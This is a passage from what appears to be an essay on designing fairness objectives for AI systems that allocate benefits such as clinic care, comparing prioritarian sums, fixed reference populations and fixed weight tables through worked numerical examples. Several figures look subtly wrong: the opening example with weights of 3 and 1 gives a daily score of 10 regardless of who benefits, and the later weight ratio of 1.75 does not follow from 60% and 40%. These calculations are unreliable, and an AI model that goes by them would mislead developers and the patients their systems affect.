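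Busa-Fekete and colleagues identify another source of bias, which arises even if the system observes everyone. Suppose that each day a clinic gives a benefit of 10 to either Ann or Bob, with equal chances. With weights of 3 and 1, the score on any single day is 10. But each of them gets 5 a day on average, and those averages score 20. If the clinic instead gave each of them 3 every day, the score would be 12 by either method. Averaging the daily scores would therefore favour this option, while scoring the averages would favour the lottery.

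*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a system should average benefits before scoring them, because scoring first and then averaging can't guarantee fair treatment. Pardeshi and colleagues also score expected benefits, partly because these describe what people get when a programme repeats the same allocation many times.

That reason holds for weekly visits, where luck evens out, but not for a single organ transplant, after which one patient has the organ and the other doesn't, even if their chances were equal. A developer who scores expected benefits in such cases is using the ex ante method, which can rank a policy higher even when it is sure to produce a worse distribution.

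### Three ways to design the objective

A developer who wants a local system to favour worse-off people could use a prioritarian sum, rank people within a reference population fixed in advance, or give each level of well-being a fixed weight taken from a wider population. The papers above don't compare these designs, so the comparison below is inferred from the formulas.

| Design | What the system needs to know | Records of people who have died |
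|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian sum | The levels of the people it affects, on a scale shared with other systems, and a concave function | Needed only for people its own choices affected |
| Fixed reference population | The levels of everyone on the list, including people it doesn't serve | Needed for everyone on the list, until a new list replaces it |
| Fixed weights | The levels of the people it affects, and a table of weights | Needed for people its choices affected, and for the table if its population includes the dead |

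The prioritarian sum requires the least information about other people, but it is sensitive to the scale. Suppose the function in both districts is minus one divided by well-being. Changing district 2 from 20 and 26 to 21 and 24 then makes things slightly worse, −0.0893 against −0.0885. If a developer first subtracts 16 from every score in district 2, so that the worst-off person in each district starts at 4, the same change becomes an improvement, −0.325 against −0.350. Such shifts are common in machine learning and usually harmless, but this one makes the system treat comfortable people as if they were badly off. The subtraction would not affect a rank-weighted system.

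With a fixed reference population, both districts could rank people on a single list of all four residents. District 1's system would then reject its change, which lowers the combined score by 3, and district 2's system would accept its own, which raises it by 1. This design requires the districts to share data, and it can go wrong when the systems act at the same time. Suppose district 1 has residents at 5 and 10 and could move them to 4 and 12, while district 2 has residents at 2 and 13 and could move them to 2.3 and 11. The combined score starts at 82. The first change alone would raise it to 83 and the second alone to 82.1, but both together would lower it to 81.1, because the person who rises to 12 overtakes the one who falls to 11. To avoid this, the systems would have to act in turn or share their plans. In a large population, two small changes would rarely interfere this much, but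 hundreds of systems acting at once might.

The developer also needs a source for the list, and people who move in after its date don't count until the next list is made. If the developer deletes people from the list when they die, the ranking of plans can reverse, as in the earlier case of Cleo's death. The same can happen when a living patient uses a legal right to have her data erased, because this would change the weight of everyone worse off than she is.

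Fixed weights avoid most of this data sharing. If 30% of the country is worse off than Ann and 70% is worse off than Bob, the Gini rule weights Ann over Bob by 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, and a local system can use that ratio without knowing who the other people are. The rule is then in effect prioritarian, as it is with a large background population, so improvements in separate districts add up if all the systems use the same table of weights.

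The table can be out of date or describe the wrong population. If the next survey shows that only 60% of people are worse off than Bob, the ratio falls to 1.75. A policy that takes two small units from Bob for each one it gives to Ann was an improvement under the old table but isn't under the new one, even though neither Ann's nor Bob's situation has changed. Less frequent updates would make such reversals rarer but leave the weights wrong for longer. The table is also a target for manipulation, since anyone who can influence the survey can influence every system that relies on the table.

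Whoever builds the table has to decide whether the wider population includes the dead. Including them could change the ratio a lot if many of them rank between Ann and Bob. A defender of rank weights who ranks everyone in history should want the dead included if anyone can estimate how their lives went.

Under all three designs, the system must keep the records of patients whose deaths its decisions may have caused or hastened. If Ann dies at level 4 and the clinic deletes her file, the average square root rises from 2.58 for Ann and Bob to 3.16 for Bob alone. If the function is −1 divided by well-being, even the sum rises, from −0.35 to −0.10. A system that learns from the remaining files could rate the treatment that killed her as a success.
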